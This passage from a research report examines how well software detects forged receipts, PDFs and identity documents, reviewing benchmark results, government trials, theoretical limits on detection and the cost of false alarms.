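5. **Stored and displayed text.** It turns the page into a picture, reads the words in the picture and compares them with the text stored in the file.

Software needs to compare a PDF's stored text with what a person sees on the page because the two can be completely different. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) show that someone can make such a PDF using only features that the PDF standard allows. Lending software that read only the stored text could then approve a loan based on an income that appears nowhere on the page. Luo, Zhang and Zhong also warn that people can manipulate metadata to mislead automated systems.

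Millet and colleagues combined steps like these in a single program and tried it on sick notes and other files. The program weights each part of the analysis and produces a score from 0 to 100. The falsified sick note that displayed the wrong doctor's name scored 54, or "High" risk. The program also found new content covering the note's entire page, 24 suspicious digits and five inconsistent dates. The unmodified letter with the missing metadata field scored 33, or "Moderate" risk.

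A score of 54 does not mean a 54% chance of forgery. The paper reports three example files, one of which was a malicious PDF rather than a forged document, and gives no overall detection or false-positive rate. The examples show that the method can find a hidden substitution, but they also suggest that a forgery and an innocent file can have similar scores.

Grobler and colleagues tested a different approach, in which software calculates codes called hashes from the contents of each page and stores them in the PDF in advance. If someone later changes the text, the codes no longer match, and the software can show which page and which block of 256 bytes changed. It caught the changes the researchers made to text, images and metadata with Adobe Acrobat, but they say it would miss a change of font. It also cannot check a PDF without these hashes, which rules out the bank statements and invoices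 that companies receive today. The hashes use no secret key, so unlike a digital signature they cannot prove who issued a document.

### Comparing a file with its issuer's usual files

General rules can make a genuine file look suspicious, as they did with the unmodified letter. El Jakani and colleagues designed TrustPaper to judge each file by a pattern learned from its issuer's genuine files rather than by general rules. Two of these researchers also worked on the program that scored the letter.

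TrustPaper gives each kind of anomaly a fixed number of points, such as 65 for an unfamiliar font and 85 for a known editing program in the metadata. In practice, a file's score was always 90% of the points for its most serious anomaly. A file with only an unfamiliar font therefore scores 58.5, which TrustPaper labels "suspicious" and sends to a person. A score above 69 counts as falsification.

El Jakani and colleagues divide forgers into four levels. A forger at level A0 uses an ordinary editor, which leaves traces in the file. At A1 the forger also restores the metadata, and at A2 the forger knows the issuer's pattern and matches it. At A3 the forger creates a new file with the same software as the issuer, which the researchers believe this kind of analysis cannot detect. They tested six types of forgery from the first three levels on certificates from two invented issuers.

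| Type of forgery | Level | Flagged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date changed, saved as an extra revision | A0 | 60 of 60 | Fonts, revisions |
| Date changed, whole file exported again | A0 | 60 of 60 | Metadata, fonts |
| Date changed, metadata restored | A1 | 60 of 60 | Fonts |
| QR code removed | A1 | 60 of 60 | QR code |
| QR code replaced | A1 | 60 of 60 | QR code |
| Date changed to fit the issuer's pattern | A2 | 0 of 60 | None |

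Using the issuer's pattern, TrustPaper flagged none of the 60 genuine test files. With general rules instead, it gave every file, genuine or forged, a score of 49.5, just above the limit of 49 for "authentic", so it could not tell them apart. For example, one of the invented issuers adds a revision to every certificate when it signs it, which a general rule against extra revisions counts as a sign of tampering.

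The perfect scores are limited evidence of how well the rules would detect real fraud. The rules always give the same result for the same kind of edit, so all 30 certificates from one issuer with one type of forgery got the same verdict. The 360 forgeries therefore amount to 12 separate tests, each repeated 30 times. The researchers also created the rules, the genuine files and the forgeries, and they warn that the results do not estimate detection rates on real certificates.

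A person would still need to resolve most alarms. Only 30 of the 300 forgeries that TrustPaper flagged scored high enough to count as falsification. If a company ignored everything below that level to save staff time, the detection rate for A0 and A1 forgeries would fall from 100% to 10%.

A lender would also need genuine files from every bank and employer whose documents it receives, and new ones whenever an issuer updates its software. After an update, honest applicants' documents will trigger alerts until someone approves the new pattern. Keeping these files current is manageable for a few large banks but much harder for thousands of small employers. The test also gave TrustPaper reliable information about the supposed issuer. If TrustPaper has to identify the issuer from the submitted file, a forger can control which issuer it identifies.

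### Consistent files and converted files

All these checks compare one piece of information with another, so they find nothing if the forger makes the two agree. The clearest example is TrustPaper, which caught every less careful edit to the date but missed all 60 of the A2 forgeries.

Ren and colleagues did not test a fully consistent set of loan documents. They acknowledge that more careful edits would have removed the mismatches behind every supported concern, though reviewers might then have noticed something else or asked the issuer for confirmation. Software can help a forger keep documents consistent, because before submission it can check 40 altered documents in seconds for a number that someone editing by hand would probably forget to change.

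The checks can still be worth doing, because many forgers are careless and adding up a receipt takes little effort. They also force a dishonest applicant to get more details right. But a passed check does not rule out a careful forgery, which is one reason to get payroll or bank data directly from its source.

PDF analysis is also limited because the file's structure is often lost before anyone can examine it. When someone prints and scans a bank statement, the new file contains a picture of the page and the scanner's metadata, but not the original fonts, revisions or hidden text. A screenshot or phone photograph has the same effect, and printing to a new PDF can replace the original metadata and revision history. Software is then left with the visible content, where it can check the sums, compare account numbers and run the pixel-based forgery detectors that did poorly on AI edits.

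Honest people often photograph a paper pay stub, print a form to sign it, or combine several statements into one file because a website accepts only one upload. A forger who submits a scan can appear to have the same reasons, but treating every scan as suspicious would mostly inconvenience honest applicants. The mortgage documents on which Shu, Wang and colleagues tested LAVA were all scanned PDFs or images. A lender can ask for the original PDF issued by the bank, but applicants who receive their statements or pay stubs on paper don't have one.

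## Identity documents: experiments and independent trials

When someone opens a bank account online, the bank usually receives only a picture of a passport or driving licence, not a PDF it could analyse. Financial firms must check who their clients are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC), and many now do this remotely. Identity cards have security features that receipts lack, so document-only checks should be most likely to succeed on them.

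### How a remote check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. **Image capture.** The applicant photographs the card with a phone or uploads an image of it.
2. **Document authentication.** Software reads the card, compares its layout and fonts with the official design, and looks for signs of tampering.
3. **Face match.** Software compares the portrait on the card with a selfie.
4. **Liveness test.** Software looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person and not a printout or a screen.

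Only the second step tests whether the card is genuine. The face match and liveness test can stop someone from using another person's card, but they do little against a forger who puts his own photograph on a card with a false name, because he is a live person whose face matches the portrait. Some firms also read a passport's chip or query the issuing authority, so they don't rely on the image alone.

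A forged card can enter the process in two ways. In a presentation attack, the applicant holds a printed fake or a screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, a forged image reaches the software without a physical card being photographed, for example through an upload page. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* explains that many detectors look for the ink patterns left by printing a fake and the wavy interference lines left by photographing a screen. An injected image may have neither of these traces.

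### Whether AI can imitate a secure card

Vinogradov (2026) suggests in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that the danger from image generators may be overstated. He tried public models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Google's Nano Banana Pro, and examined the results as a document examiner would. The models reproduced the general layout and colours of a card, but they smoothed away fine background patterns, made tiny print unreadable and often changed parts of the card they were supposed to leave alone. A portrait meant to look laser-engraved came out closer to a grey digital photograph.

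These failures all occur because an image model imitates the general appearance of an identity card's texture without the physical process that produces it. Manufacturers make the cards from special materials, using methods such as laser engraving and offset printing, and each method leaves its own texture.

Vinogradov's qualitative study uses examples chosen to illustrate the failures. He did not measure how often they occur, and he did not submit anything to a working identity check. He posted the paper in January 2026, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-Image-2, so some of the failures may already be less common.

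*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* reports that in 200 attempts to insert text into identity cards, the models produced correct characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Malformed characters could therefore expose many fake Bengali cards but few fake American driving licences.

An obvious objection to Vinogradov's argument is that a remote checker never handles the card. A border officer can tilt it, feel the engraving and put it under ultraviolet light, while a bank may see only a compressed photograph. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, warns in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) that a check may never examine some of a card's security features, because they are invisible to a phone in ordinary light. Vinogradov concedes much of this, calling low-quality pictures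 a major vulnerability because blur, compression and poor lighting hide the details that distinguish a real card from a fake.

FIDO also sorts identity documents into five tiers by their security features. For a document in the lowest tier, which has no physical security features, FIDO says that "confidence in its authenticity based on a digital image is nil". The tiers do not cover receipts or bank statements, but most of those have no physical security features either.

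*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* comes close to testing the objection. The researchers used generative editing to make 140 fake cards, printed them on PVC and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 images. They compared these with 136 images of genuine cards. The fakes had been through a real printer and camera, but plain PVC cards lack features such as holograms and special inks. The table shows results for five of the nine models tested. The first two columns of figures use each model's default threshold, and the last uses a stricter one that lets through only 10% of the fakes.

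| | Fakes accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-5 did best at the stricter threshold but would still have rejected about one in four honest applicants. EdgeDoc, built for identity documents, rejected most of the genuine cards even at its default threshold.

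The researchers also report that every model would reject more than 70% of genuine cards if only 1% of fakes could pass. That figure is less reliable than it looks because 1% of 560 images is five or six, and each card appears four times, so two unusually convincing cards could have determined the threshold. The results table may also contain a copying error, because GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini have the same average score and spread on the fakes to three decimal places.

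For these nine models, the experiment supports the objection, because the missing security features did not reliably reveal the fakes in a photograph. But none of the models is a commercial identity-checking product, and a system trained on many genuine examples of a particular card might find evidence that they missed.

A firm can also collect better evidence. Vinogradov cites advice from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, that firms ask for a short video of the applicant tilting the card, because a real hologram looks different as the card moves. This should help against a flat printed copy, but it helps less if the firm cannot be sure that the video came from the applicant's camera.

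### Invented cards and real ones

Privacy law and rules against tampering with official documents make it hard for researchers to publish forged passports. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues avoided this problem by designing their own cards for *FantasyID*, a dataset they released in 2025. They created 13 designs in ten languages, with invented personal details and photographs of real people. They then printed 362 plastic cards and captured each one with two phones and an office scanner, producing 1,086 genuine images.

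The researchers made the forgeries by using AI tools to swap the face or replace some of the text in the captured images. They did not reprint the altered cards, so the forgeries imitate an injection attack. They tested four existing detectors, without further training, on 300 genuine images and 1,085 forgeries. They set each detector's threshold on a separate group of cards so that 10% of the forgeries in that group would pass.

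| | Genuine cards rejected | Text edits accepted | Face swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 0.1% or fewer | 28.0% |
| TruFor | 62.0% | 0.1% or fewer | 34.7% |
| FatFormer | 92.3% | 1.1% to 16.8% | 24.0% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 7.4% to 14.1% | 7.3% |

The text column combines two sets of forgeries, one based on familiar card designs and one on new designs. The paper counts a genuine card as a "positive", so its false negative rate of about 50% is the share of genuine cards rejected, not the share of forgeries missed.

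UniFD appears good at catching face swaps only because it rejected nearly everything. Both UniFD and FatFormer shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before analysing it, which removes much of the evidence around small text. Detail can therefore be lost in the checking software as well as in the camera.

TruFor's results are more encouraging than its 62% suggests. Its AUC on the text edits was above 0.99, but the threshold that suited the first group of cards was far too strict for the second. A firm could avoid many of those false alarms by tuning the threshold on its own customers' cards. Tuning would not help much with the face swaps, where the AUC was only 0.56.

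TruFor did much better on these text edits than on the forged receipts and forms in AIForge-Doc. Korshunov and colleagues say their text edits were easier to detect because the simple method used to blend the new text into the card left traces like those of cutting and pasting, which TruFor is good at finding, whereas the face-swapping tool blurred the edges. The editing tools also date from 2023 and 2024, before the image models that alarmed accountants.

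A competition the same year tested whether detectors trained on these invented cards would work on real ones. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 teams entered detectors, which the organisers tested on FantasyID and on 20,000 images of real identity documents that no team had seen. PXL Vision, a company that helped organise the competition, supplied the real documents. The table gives F1 scores for three of the teams and for TruFor, the baseline.

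| | FantasyID | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| TruFor | 0.807 | 0.662 |

Only six teams beat the baseline overall. Sunlight was almost perfect on FantasyID's invented cards but lost more than a quarter of its score on real documents, where UAM-Biometrics did best. A bank that chose a detector by its FantasyID score would therefore have missed the one that did best on real documents. The organisers do not report the proportions of genuine and forged documents in the private set, so nobody can convert these scores into the share of customers a bank would turn away.

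Sunlight also found that the genuine images in FantasyID had a JPEG quality of 95, while the forged ones had a quality of 75. As in the TextRich test, a detector could score well from the compression alone. Sunlight varied the compression during training, which should have reduced this problem, but other teams may not have done so.

The forgeries hardest to detect changed a single field on a real document, such as a birth date, expiry date or name, and smoothed the edges of the edit. No team did better than chance on these. They are also among the edits most useful to a forger, since they can make an expired card look valid or a teenager look like an adult. The team Reagvis added checks on fonts, edges and impossible dates to TruFor, but its score on real documents rose only from 0.662 to 0.663. Checks for impossible dates cannot detect a false date that is plausible.

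Other competitions have concentrated on fakes shown to a camera, where progress is clearer. They report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine cards rejected. The best result fell from 21.87% in the first competition to 6.36% in the harder part of the second (Tapia, 2025). The 6.36% entry came from Incode, a company that sells identity checks. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incode also won part of that competition, with an average rank score of 27.82%. This score is a weighted average of the share of genuine cards a detector rejects when it may accept 10%, 5% or 1% of fakes, with half the weight on the 1% setting. Even a winning detector can therefore reject many honest applicants when a bank wants to stop nearly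 every fake.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* notes that detectors trained on large private company datasets have done much better in these competitions than those trained on public data. Academic tests may therefore underestimate the best commercial products. The survey also found no public dataset that combined physical fakes, digital edits and fully AI-generated cards, and only one that contained material from real identity documents.

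### Government trials of commercial products

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has twice tested commercial systems for checking identity documents. In the first trial, 12 systems examined 1,000 real state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, using several kinds of smartphone. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, performance depended on both the phone and the state that issued the card.

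DHS did not publish the error rates for this part of the trial, to avoid helping fraudsters. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* quotes DHS official Arun Vemury calling them "quite large".

DHS released more detail about the second trial, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, but did not name the companies. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document systems accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine cards. Only one system met the minimum on both measures.

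The systems' error rates varied widely. One rejected 0.6% of genuine cards and accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so fakes passed at more than three times the rate of genuine cards.

Microblink, which sells identity checks, says it achieved the best balance of errors, accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine cards. Its figures are consistent with what was reported about the leading anonymous system. They also qualify the objection to Vinogradov by suggesting that a remote image can hold enough information to expose most of the fakes in this trial. Other products' poor results may therefore be due as much to their software as to the limits of a photograph.

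The trial does not establish whether the same product would catch AI-made cards. DHS obtained the fakes by working with the Homeland Security Investigations laboratory, and Biometric Update does not mention any made with AI. Incode says that it met goals for resisting injection attacks, among others, but Biometric Update's account of the document test does not mention such attacks. Accounts of the trial's size also differ. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states.

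Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* announced a newer competition that covers physical alterations, digital edits made with generative AI, and printed and photographed fakes. The competition could help fill the gap left by the DHS trials, although the company running it sells document checks.

Face matching and liveness detection, the other steps in a remote check, did better than document authentication in the DHS trials. In the 2025 rally, 10 of the 16 face-matching systems met the minimum standards. In the earlier trial, about 63% of the face-matching systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time, although impostors demographically similar to their victims were ten times as successful. The median liveness system had an error rate of 2% on printed and on-screen faces, but the worst system's rate was 88%. Accurate face matching and liveness detection would protect the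 owner of a stolen card, but they wouldn't expose a forged card that shows the applicant's own face.

Remote checks can also reject honest applicants from some demographic groups more often than others. Digital Government Hub describes a study of five commercial products with 3,991 participants. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people but treated demographic groups similarly. Another rejected Black participants and those with darker skin more often than others. The study tested the whole remote check, so its results do not show how much of the difference came from the document check.

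### What certification and NIST's guidelines require

The DHS trials led to a rule of thumb that buyers should choose document systems with error rates below 10%. According to Biometric Update, NIST included this recommendation in SP 800-63-4, the current version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*. At least two of the seven systems in the 2025 rally accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so they would not meet this threshold.

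Ten per cent is a modest standard for a check used alone. If a forger applies to seven firms, each with an independent 10% chance of accepting the fake, the forger has a 52% chance of getting past at least one. If the firms all use the same software, the result depends much more on whether that software detects that fake. NIST's separate requirement to check the applicant's details against another source should reduce this risk.

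FIDO runs a certification programme in which accredited laboratories test document-checking products. The tests cover both wholly fabricated cards and altered genuine ones. But FIDO Alliance leaves several real risks outside this part of the programme:

- The test does not check whether the original card is physically present, so an unaltered scan of a genuine card counts as genuine.
- A separate set of requirements for face verification deals with injection attacks.
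- The test measures only automated decisions, even if the company also uses human reviewers.
- The two lowest tiers of document are excluded, because they have too few security features for software and a phone to detect fraud effectively.

The first exclusion matters because a thief may have a genuine picture of someone else's passport. A document detector should not flag that picture as a forgery, so the bank has to rely on the face match, the liveness test or evidence from outside the image.

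FIDO's requirements treat deepfakes as one method of fraud. A certificate does not by itself show how many AI-made cards a product would catch, and it cannot show how the product would handle cards from a generator released after the test. The requirements also describe their limits on accepted fakes and rejected genuine cards as examples that need further discussion.

Veriff (2026), an identity-checking company, announced in April that it was one of the first companies to receive the certification, for its fully automatic product. The FIDO Alliance's *DocAuth Resource Documentation* listed 28 September 2026 as the end date for version 1.2 of the requirements, so buyers should ask which version a certificate covers.

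### OnlyFake and fakes that passed real checks

Laboratory results do not measure how often forged cards pass checks in real use. The best-known case is OnlyFake, an underground website that sold images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. An investigation by the news site 404 Media brought it to wide attention in February 2024. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* reports that the site's operator sold more than 10,000 documents worldwide and pleaded guilty after being arrested.

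Vinogradov cites media reports and online discussions that describe people using images said to come from OnlyFake to pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and financial-technology firms, including Coinbase, Revolut and PayPal. These reports make it likely that some fakes worked, but they give no success rate. The guilty plea does not give one either, because it concerns the seller, and many of the 10,000 buyers may have failed to pass a check or never tried.

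It is also unclear how much AI the site used. OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", and *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* calls the site's products AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly put new details into templates with ordinary editing software, perhaps using AI for portraits and signatures. He bases this on published samples and on similar services. Images from one such service, VerifTools, contain metadata from standard image editors.

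If Vinogradov is right, OnlyFake is weak evidence of what image generators can do, but still strong evidence against relying on a picture of a card. The buyers needed only an image good enough to pass the firm's software checks. Better AI would make such images cheaper or more varied, but forgeries could apparently pass some checks without it.

Better evidence comes from re-examining cards that firms have already checked. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes a system by Li and colleagues that groups cards with similar visual traces, which can reveal a batch from the same forger. Among 20,448 real-world Canadian identity cards, the system found 276 cases of physical fraud, of which existing detectors had missed 222, or 80%. This figure covers only the fraud that the system found, so the detectors' overall miss rate could be different. The system also depends on comparing many cards,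 so it has no batch to find when a forger makes only one.

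## Theoretical limits and the cost of false alarms

A detector may miss a forgery because its developers trained or tuned it badly, which they can fix. But if nothing in the forgery differs from a genuine document, no detector can catch it reliably. A theorem first proved for AI-written text limits how well any detector can perform when genuine and forged items overlap. Even a detector that performs well may not be worth running on receipts for small amounts, because most of its alarms will be false.

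### How overlap limits a detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources are on a scale from 0 to 1. Here the sources are the genuine documents a company receives and the forgeries. TV is 0 if both sources produce each possible document equally often, and 1 if no document could come from both. Between these extremes, TV is 1 minus the sources' overlap, as Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*.

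Suppose a checker can see only whether a receipt is crumpled, folded or flat. The shares below are invented.

| | Genuine receipts | Forged receipts | Overlap (the smaller share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crumpled | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Folded | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Flat | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The distributions of genuine and forged receipts overlap by 80%, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2. The checker's best rule is to flag flat receipts, which catches 40% of the forgeries but also flags 20% of the genuine receipts. The 20-point difference between those rates equals TV, and no other rule can make it larger.

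Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to prove a limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof takes three steps:

1. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV.
2. The best conceivable curve therefore starts at a detection rate equal to TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there.
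3. The area under that curve is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For some pairs of sources, even the best detector falls short of this limit. The best detector for the invented receipts has an AUC of 0.63.

The limit is more severe at the low false-positive rates that companies need. If TV is 0.2 and a company can wrongly flag at most 2% of genuine documents, it can catch at most 22% of forgeries. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

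### Whether the limit applies to documents

The theorem holds for any two sources, so it covers receipts as well as essays. It matters in practice only if TV is small. The detector tests described earlier did not measure TV, but they do give a minimum for it. DDA caught 59.4% of recreated documents while flagging 5% of genuine ones, so TV for those images was at least about 0.54. TruFor's AUC of 0.599 on the second AIForge-Doc set implies only that TV was at least 0.10. That score gives no maximum, because a better detector might find differences that TruFor missed, so the low scores on that set don't prove that the forgeries are inherently undetectable.

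TV is small only if forgeries match genuine documents in everything the checker receives, including the pixels, file structure and sums. One reliable giveaway, such as a mark the generator adds on purpose, keeps TV high. Compression in the upload system can remove giveaways, but it cannot create new ones if it treats forged and genuine documents alike.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect total variation (TV) to shrink as generators improve, but they call this an assumption. Their evidence comes from a small artificial dataset and from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original text.

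Researchers have since argued both sides for images. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that if a generator reproduces the range of real images exactly, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. The title overstates this result, because the proof does not cover a generator that is even slightly wrong. In their experiments, one detector was almost perfect on most of the 19 collections of small images after retraining. Detectors generally had most trouble with very simple images, which the generator had learned almost perfectly, and with very varied ones, where its mistakes looked like normal variation.

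Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, found that the differences between real and generated images are hard to erase. They blurred, cropped and shrank both kinds and trained new classifiers on each version. The classifiers did no better than chance only when little of the picture was left, such as a face shrunk from 256 by 256 pixels to 4 by 4. This suggests that generators make errors in a picture's overall structure as well as in its fine detail.

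That is good evidence that detecting AI images is still possible, but it is less reassuring for an employer. The images showed digits, faces and general scenes, and many came from older generators. Each classifier had also trained on output from the generator it was tested on, which an employer's detector often has not. The classifiers could tell original digits from almost invisibly blurred copies more than 90% of the time, so some of their success could come from incidental differences in how the researchers processed real and generated images.

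The limit probably matters more for downloaded PDFs than for photographs. A forger who creates a bank statement with the bank's own software could match a genuine file exactly, a case that El Jakani and colleagues thought undetectable. A forger who generates a photograph of a receipt also has to imitate paper, lighting and camera noise. An edit to a single digit in a real photograph falls between these two cases.

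### Many documents from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) respond to the theorem in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, arguing that a detector can judge several items from the same source together. Small differences add up, so detection becomes possible with enough items unless TV is exactly 0. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so a detector needs on the order of 25 items when TV is 0.2 and 100 when it is 0.1, and more for a higher AUC.

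To illustrate this with the crumpled, folded and flat receipts, suppose a forger submits only forged receipts, an honest employee submits only genuine ones, and the employer counts the flat receipts.

| Receipts from each person | Rule for flagging the person | Forgers caught | Honest employees flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is flat | 40% | 20% |
| 25 | At least 8 are flat | 84.6% | 10.9% |
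| 100 | At least 30 are flat | 98.5% | 1.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the detector's scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUC to only about 0.81, so part of the improvement may come from how the researchers paired the passages.

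Few expense cheats supply enough forgeries for this method. Those AppZen caught had submitted about two AI-made receipts each. Most people who fake receipts presumably also submit real ones, which dilutes the evidence. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, calculate this effect for text in which some sentences look human. If a share α of the items looks genuine, the number needed for detection grows with 1/((1 − α)² × TV²). By this formula, detecting an employee who forges one claim in ten would take about 100 times as many receipts as detecting one who forges them all, or roughly 2,500 receipts if TV is 0.2.

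Judging people by their whole record can also be unfair. An honest employee who scans every receipt on a flatbed scanner might submit mostly flat images. Each new receipt would make her look more like a forger, and an employer using the rule for 25 receipts could become wrongly confident that she is one. Schnell makes a similar objection to detectors of AI text, because people write in many different ways, so there is no single standard for human writing. He cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers.

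Comparing documents from many people is more promising when forgeries share a template. Two genuine receipts from different restaurants should not have the same crease in the same place, so even one match is strong evidence of forgery. The system that found fraudulent Canadian identity cards relied on such shared traces. An employer would see a match only if at least two people had submitted receipts made from the same template. A software firm that serves many employers is more likely to find one.

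Forgers may also be able to reduce the difference that this method adds up across items. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, prove that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting can bring machine text closer and closer to human writing. Those conditions are specific to text, so the proof may not carry over to receipts. If forgers can reduce the difference in receipts too, the number of items the detector needs will rise, because it quadruples each time TV halves.

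### Genuine documents behind false claims

Suppose an employee buys a $400 conference ticket, submits the receipt, then cancels the ticket and keeps both the refund and the reimbursement. The receipt is genuine, and an honest colleague who attended the conference would submit one just like it. The total variation distance between the honest and dishonest receipts is 0, so no detector can do better than guessing, even with 100 such receipts.

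A loan applicant can likewise submit a real pay stub from a job he has since lost, or a real bank statement that shows money a friend lent him for a week. An employee can claim a family dinner as a client lunch.

A fake receipt can also record a real purchase, because some people use AI to replace receipts they have lost. A perfect forgery detector would therefore approve the refunded ticket and flag the receipts for some lunches that employees really paid for.

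Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, make a related argument about impersonation in voice and video calls. They write that even perfect detection of synthetic media would not guarantee that deception is prevented, because a warning can come too late or the recipient can ignore it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence, cautions that a positive result from a detector gives little information about intent.

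### What each alarm is worth

Even when forged documents differ from genuine ones, a company has to decide whether the alarms are worth reviewing. Suppose it receives one million receipts, 1,000 of them forged, and its detector catches 90% of the forgeries with a false-positive rate of 2%. Few detectors did this well in the laboratory tests.

1. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 forged receipts.
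2. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 genuine receipts, or 19,980.
3. Of the 20,880 alarms, 900 are right, or 4.3%.
4. At about $101 per forgery, AppZen's average for AI-made receipts, the 900 forgeries are worth $90,900. Each review therefore protects about $4.35.

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, $4.35 pays for less than nine minutes. In that time the reviewer has to open the claim, contact the employee and reach a decision. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

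| Change to the example | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Protected per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,880 | 4.3% | $4.35 |
| Detector catches every forgery | 20,980 | 4.8% | $4.81 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.2% | 2,898 | 31.1% | $31.37 |
| Detector catches 50%, false-positive rate is 0.2% | 2,498 | 20.0% | $20.22 |
| Share of forged receipts rises to 1% | 28,800 | 31.3% | $31.56 |
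| Average forgery is worth $1,000 | 20,880 | 4.3% | $43.10 |

Catching every forgery would raise the value of each review by only 46 cents, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would make each review about seven times as valuable. If a review costs $20, the detector in the original example would need a false-positive rate below about 0.36% for reviews to be worth their cost.

According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection software needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Ho and colleagues show how quickly the share of correct interventions changes with the base rate. If a detector stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions, 47.6% of its interventions are correct when 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% when 0.1% are, and 0.9% when 0.01% are.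 The detector's AUC is the same in all three cases, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how many alarms will be false.

Combining several detectors can make this problem worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an ensemble with 9.4 times the false-positive rate of a single image detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

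A company also has to choose a threshold, and the average value of a review can mislead it. Suppose a detector can catch 90% of forgeries with a false-positive rate of 2% at a loose setting, or 50% with a rate of 0.2% at a strict one. The loose setting protects another $40,400 but requires 18,382 more reviews, so each extra review protects only $2.20. If a review costs $3, the loose setting still makes money overall, but less than the strict one.

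These figures assume that every review reaches the right answer, but a reviewer who only looks at the image again may do no better than the detector. The figures also leave out the burden on honest employees, who would have to answer questions about 19,980 genuine receipts. When only one alarm in 23 is correct, reviewers may start approving flagged claims without checking them properly.

Larger losses can justify far more false alarms. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with forged income documents, and would lose an average of $20,000 on each forgery. The same detector would raise 288 alarms, 90 of them correct, so each review would protect an average of $6,250. Phoning the employer would cost little by comparison, although wrongly rejecting an honest borrower does more harm than questioning a lunch expense. Ho and colleagues make the same point about calling back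 before a large money transfer. They add that a company can raise the share of alarms that are correct by checking only high-value decisions, if attacks are more common among them.

### Why an imperfect detector can still pay

A detector can be useful even when nearly all its alarms are false. If the company in the example reviewed 20,880 receipts at random, it would expect to find about 21 forgeries. If it reviewed the 20,880 receipts flagged by the detector, it would expect to find 900. A flagged receipt is therefore 43 times as likely to be forged as a random one, which gives the company good reason to ask for a card record but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

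Insurers face a similar choice about which claims to investigate. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2008) shows that an insurer's best policy is to send claims with certain warning signs to a special investigation unit. This policy also deters false claims.

A check can deter fraud without being very accurate. An employee who fakes a $101 receipt gains $101 if nobody notices and pays a penalty if someone does. If the employer catches 10% of fakes, the employee loses money on average once the penalty exceeds $909. For most people, losing a job costs much more than that. If the employer catches 90%, a penalty of about $11 is enough. Real employees may not know the detection rate or make this calculation, so the effect depends partly on whether they believe the employer checks.

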